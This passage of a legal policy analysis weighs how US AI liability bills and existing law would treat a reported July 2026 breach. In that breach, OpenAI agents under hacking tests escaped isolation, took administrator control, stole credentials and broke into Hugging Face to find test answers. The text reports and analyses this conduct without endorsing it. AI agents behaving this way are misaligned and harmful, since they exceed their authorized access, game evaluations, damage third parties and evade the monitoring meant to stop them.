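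Even then, Trump could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate (Akin, *A Political Shakeup*, 2026). If every Democrat voted to override, they would still need 32 House Republicans and 13 Republican senators. A liability bill is therefore unlikely to become law before 2029 unless Trump accepts it or Congress attaches it to legislation he can't easily reject, such as a spending bill.

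The rival bills also have to start again in January, and some will need new sponsors. Durbin and Lummis did not run for reelection. Durbin's departure matters more for liability, because he is the top Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee and would have been well placed to advance the AI LEAD Act. Hawley's and Murphy's terms run until 2031, so their hacking bill can return with the same bipartisan sponsors. Trahan's draft has no announced Senate partner. Hawley is a plausible one because he has backed strict liability for defective AI systems in the AI LEAD Act.

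Liability legislation will also have to compete with other priorities for Congress's time. Schumer's stated priorities are the cost of living, corruption and checking Trump's conduct at home and abroad. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who praised the bipartisan FRONTIER Act in *What They're Saying*, published by Trahan's office, called even that bill a "pretty heavy lift". He said so before the midterms, which made passage through the House easier. If Trahan brings the FRONTIER Act back in 2027, she could add the liability rules to it. That would put them in a better-known bill, but the bill might lose some of its Republican support.

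## A worked case: the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face has not sued, but the two companies have published enough about the incident to work through the claim Hugging Face could bring.

### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells to customers. The other was a research prototype it never meant to release, and agents running on the prototype did most of the damage. OpenAI had tried to cut the tests off from the internet, but agents began getting out on July 8. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, looking for answers to the tests. They ran their own code there, took working credentials and downloaded four private code repositories,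 according to OpenAI's August technical report.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with public models. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It gave no figure for its losses. According to its later timeline, which Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, all apparently related to the tests.

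OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. In that statement, OpenAI (2026) called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said it had deliberately left safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

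In return, Delangue asked OpenAI to release the agents' logs and commit $100 million worth of computing power to cyber defense, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Neither company has announced a payment.

On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in California over the breach. LASST argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", as quoted by Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports that the suit relies on California's computer-access and unfair-competition statutes. The article also describes a suit by Florida's attorney general that cites the breach. Hugging Face is not part of LASST's suit. LASST bases its right to sue on the staff time and resources it spent on the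 incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. It wants a court order to prevent further hacking, and OpenAI says the case has no merit, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

The breach is an unusually clear case of harm to a third party. No outside customer instructed the agents or chose their permissions, so OpenAI was both the developer and the operator. Hugging Face had neither bought nor used the agents, though OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer. Hugging Face may also have an OpenAI account, since it first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models from providers it did not name. OpenAI would look for an arbitration clause in the terms of any such account, but a clause about using its models would be hard to apply to a break-in.

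### The claim under existing law

Suppose Hugging Face sued for $10 million: $3 million for investigation and repair, $1 million for downtime and $6 million for lost customers. These figures are invented. Suppose also that California law applies, since OpenAI has its headquarters there.

Hugging Face could easily prove that OpenAI's agents carried out the breach, because OpenAI has admitted it. Hugging Face could use OpenAI's published account as evidence, since courts generally admit a party's own statements against it. Some of the credentials OpenAI found among its agents' files were also ones that Hugging Face already knew an attacker had taken.

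**Foreseeability.** OpenAI would argue that nobody could have expected the breach, which its technical report calls the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorization. But the same report describes warning signs from May, when agents in other training runs used login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed online. Around May 26, an internal team also saw an agent getting internet access it was not supposed to have. Hugging Face would want that team's messages to show what OpenAI knew and when.

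The best evidence of carelessness is OpenAI's response to two later alarms. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to a hacking test but advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, after a second alarm, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline and added restrictions. It resumed hacking tests on July 7, and agents reached the internet the next day.

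OpenAI could answer that it fixed the flaws it had found and that the agents then exploited one nobody knew about. Hugging Face would argue that a reasonable developer would have kept the tests off until it understood what its agents were doing. OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The test's design may also matter. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Removing them would have been an easy precaution. The test's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible, so Hugging Face would ask whether OpenAI knew this before July.

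The missing safeguards are weaker evidence than they first appear. OpenAI found afterward that a review system in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But the test was meant to show what the models could do without such protection, which developers need to know. The better argument is that a company that switches off safeguards must isolate and monitor its models more carefully.

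Accounts of OpenAI's monitoring partly conflict. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that, according to Reuters' sources, OpenAI did not know what had happened until after the attack was contained. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the activity. Even by OpenAI's dates, it did not detect the three-day intrusion while it was happening.

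Hugging Face would need the agents' logs and the staff's incident records to settle these points. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike partly to assist its lawyers, so it may claim that CrowdStrike's findings are confidential. In 2020, however, a federal court rejected a similar claim and ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a breach.

**Causation.** Keeping the tests off after July 5 would probably have prevented the breach, because the breach arose from the tests that OpenAI resumed. A claim based on slow monitoring would be harder to prove, because Hugging Face would have to show how much damage an earlier alert would have avoided.

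Hugging Face has acknowledged and fixed security flaws of its own, so a jury could assign it part of the fault. If its share were 20 percent, a $10 million award would fall to $8 million.

**Losses.** OpenAI would invoke the economic loss rule, arguing that the agents damaged no property. Hugging Face would point to the machines it had to rebuild. If the court accepts the need to rebuild them as property damage, Hugging Face should be able to recover the cost of repair and downtime.

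Lost customers are much harder to prove. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face has 200,000 business clients and that Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.9 billion less than two months after the breach. OpenAI would ask why Nvidia agreed to pay so much for a company that was losing customers. The invented $6 million is $30 per business client, and normal customer turnover could easily hide a loss that small. Hugging Face would need cancellation records and testimony from customers who left because of the breach.

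Products liability adds little, because OpenAI never put the prototype on the market.

Under the hacking statutes, the problem is different: Hugging Face would have to prove OpenAI's intent. The agents clearly entered without permission, and the $3 million for investigation and repair far exceeds the $5,000 minimum in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But OpenAI calls the agents' actions "unintended", and Delangue's remark helps it, even though that Act does not require malice. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. However, OpenAI could have known that agents had attacked its own systems without knowing that they would enter someone else's. OpenAI also did not connect the intrusion to its agents until a week after it ended, so unlike the defendant in *Power Ventures*, it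 did not continue after a warning.

California's computer-access statute requires knowing access, but it expressly lets the owner of a computer sue for damages and lawyers' fees. Hugging Face, unlike LASST, is an owner. It has not sued, but it would benefit most if the California court accepts LASST's argument that the agents' conduct counts as OpenAI's.

### The claim under the CLAIM Act draft

Suppose each bill had been law in July 2026. A CLAIM Act enacted after the breach probably would not cover it unless its text made it retroactive, because courts presume that new liability applies only to later conduct.

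Under the rule that Stanciuc describes, Hugging Face would not have to prove carelessness. The argument over June 27 and July 5 would mostly drop out, along with the need for OpenAI's internal messages. What it would have to prove instead depends on the draft's wording:

- If the test is a defect, Hugging Face could cite OpenAI's own experiments. With the standard instructions and software of its coding product, the models' tendency to attack outside the task could fall to less than 1 percent of the original rate. OpenAI would reply that a research prototype is not a product.
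- If the court judges the agents' conduct as if a person had acted, Hugging Face should win. A person who used stolen credentials to enter a company's systems and copy its private code would be liable.
- If causing the harm is enough, OpenAI's admission settles most of the case.

The amount of any award depends on the bill's wording too. A bill limited to physical damage might leave Hugging Face with nothing, while one that includes financial loss could cover all $10 million. The wording would also determine whether Hugging Face's own security flaws reduce the award, and whether a developer is liable for an agent it was only testing.

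### The claim under the AI LEAD Act

Hugging Face would probably lose at the start because it is a corporation and the bill gives private claims to individuals. It could point to section 101 of the U.S. Senate text, whose heading refers to "harm to business or consumer". Courts can use a heading to interpret an unclear provision, but a heading rarely overrides the provision's words.

If Congress corrected the wording, Hugging Face would have to choose its legal ground for liability carefully. Strict liability fits poorly because OpenAI had not sold or distributed the prototype. OpenAI did sell GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would argue that the test version lacked the safeguards customers get and played a minor part. Hugging Face would then have to separate the damage done by each model's agents, even though the agents shared stolen credentials.

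One could also argue that OpenAI did not build what it meant to build. In ordinary products liability, an item that departs from its intended design has a manufacturing defect, and OpenAI says that training had rewarded behavior it did not want. But Drug & Device Law (2025) notes that the bill has no standalone claim for manufacturing defects.

That leaves careless design. Hugging Face would again rely on OpenAI's experiments to show a safer version was feasible, and OpenAI would again say the safer version would have defeated the test's purpose. The parties would also dispute whether isolation and monitoring are part of a model's design.

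### The claim under the AI Agent Accountability Act

OpenAI was running a hacking test, so it could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack. Under the bill, as MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes it, the dispute would therefore be over whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable, and the evidence from June 27 and July 5 would matter again.

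OpenAI was also the operator, so Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI knowingly ran agents that recklessly caused damage. If recklessness refers to the agents, their use of other people's credentials is strong evidence. If it refers to OpenAI, the decision to resume testing on July 7 matters most. Hugging Face would say that OpenAI ignored a known danger, and OpenAI would say that it had responded with new restrictions.

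Even then, Hugging Face might be unable to collect damages, and a court order against further hacking would achieve little now that OpenAI has shut down the prototype.

### What Hugging Face could recover

The table assumes that Hugging Face has proved each loss and overcome the obstacle in the last column.

| Law | Investigation and repair ($3 million) | Downtime ($1 million) | Lost customers ($6 million) | Main obstacle |
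|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Showing property damage |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Proving intent |
| California computer-access statute | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Proving knowing access |
| CLAIM Act draft | Depends on text | Depends on text | Depends on text | Which harms the bill covers |
| AI LEAD Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Corporations probably can't sue |
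| AI Agent Accountability Act | Probably | Probably | Disputed | Private damages may be unavailable |

The dispute over lost customers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act comes from two court decisions. In 2004 the federal appeals court that covers California allowed a company to recover for lost business and goodwill. In 2021 the Supreme Court described the Act's definitions of damage and loss as focused on technological harm, such as corrupted files. Losing customers because the site was down fits that description better than losing them because they no longer trusted it. The AI Agent Accountability Act builds on the same statute, so the same dispute would probably arise under it.

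### If a paying customer had run the agents

Suppose a security company had licensed the agents to test its own network, and they broke into Hugging Face instead. OpenAI's product safeguards would normally be on, which would make OpenAI look more careful. Hugging Face would have to explain why the safeguards failed, and some of the evidence would be in the security company's files. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), writing about a separate Senate bill on consumer agents, expects liability questions when an agent follows an ambiguous instruction or exceeds its authority.

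In California, defendants are jointly liable for financial losses. If Hugging Face lost $10 million and a jury put 50 percent of the fault on OpenAI, 30 percent on the customer and 20 percent on Hugging Face, Hugging Face could collect $8 million from OpenAI alone. OpenAI could then seek $3 million from the customer, or try to recover more under their contract.

The AI LEAD Act's strict liability ground becomes available because OpenAI has sold the agent, but Hugging Face would still have to show that the word "individual" does not bar its claim. The customer could ask to be dismissed from the case because OpenAI can afford the judgment. Under the AI Agent Accountability Act, OpenAI would be responsible as developer and the customer as operator. Public descriptions of the CLAIM Act name only developers, so Hugging Face might have to sue the customer under existing law.

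### If the customer had ordered the attack

The customer's intent would now be obvious, so Hugging Face would have a strong claim against it under both hacking statutes. The customer might be abroad or have no money, which makes OpenAI the defendant worth suing.

The claim against OpenAI becomes weaker. OpenAI would say that the customer's crime caused the harm, and would point to the systems in its products that detect and block dangerous hacking requests. Hugging Face would want to know whether those systems flagged the request and whether anyone acted on it. OpenAI is in a weak position if the agent complied with an undisguised request for an attack, but it has a good defense under any rule that considers care if the customer spent weeks disguising the request.

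Under both Senate bills, a court would still consider whether OpenAI had guarded against this kind of misuse. Under the CLAIM Act, the result depends on whether the draft makes an exception for deliberate misuse. Without one, a developer could be liable for the full loss even if it had blocked many similar requests.

### If someone had altered an open-weight model

Suppose a stranger had downloaded a published model, removed its safety training and used it to attack Hugging Face. The first problem would be finding anyone to sue. Hugging Face said in its July 16 disclosure that it could not tell whether the attacker was using a hosted model or an open-weight one. It learned the answer because OpenAI had records of its own agents and came forward. The original developer of a downloaded model has no such records of how other people use it.

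The person who altered the model is the natural defendant and would count as a developer under the AI LEAD Act. Whether they would also count as one under the CLAIM Act depends on how the draft defines "developer."

A claim against the original developer would concern its decision to publish the weights. Many of the safeguards OpenAI describes, such as a second model that reviews risky actions, run alongside the model and do not come with downloaded weights. Hugging Face could argue that safeguards are not reasonable if anyone can run the model without them. It might hesitate, because its business is hosting models that other people publish, and a rule that made distributors liable for harm done by altered models could make it a defendant in a later case.

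### If the victim had been a person whose data leaked

Suppose one of the private datasets held a woman's medical records and the agents posted them online. The AI LEAD Act would let her sue because she is an individual, though Hugging Face probably could not. The act also covers psychological and reputational harm. In federal court she would need to show a concrete injury, and fear that someone might misuse the records later is usually not enough for damages.

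Under existing law, she could more easily prove that the records were hers than that OpenAI owed her money. Courts recognize the costs of actual identity theft as a loss, but often not distress alone. She would also have to prove that her records leaked in this breach and not an earlier one. With perhaps a few hundred dollars at stake, she would probably need a class action. The CLAIM Act would help her only if it covers privacy harm.

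She might also find it simpler to sue Hugging Face. A California privacy statute lets residents claim roughly $100 to $800 each when a business's poor security exposes certain sensitive data. A leak affecting 10,000 people could cost Hugging Face $1 million to $8 million, which it would then try to recover from OpenAI.
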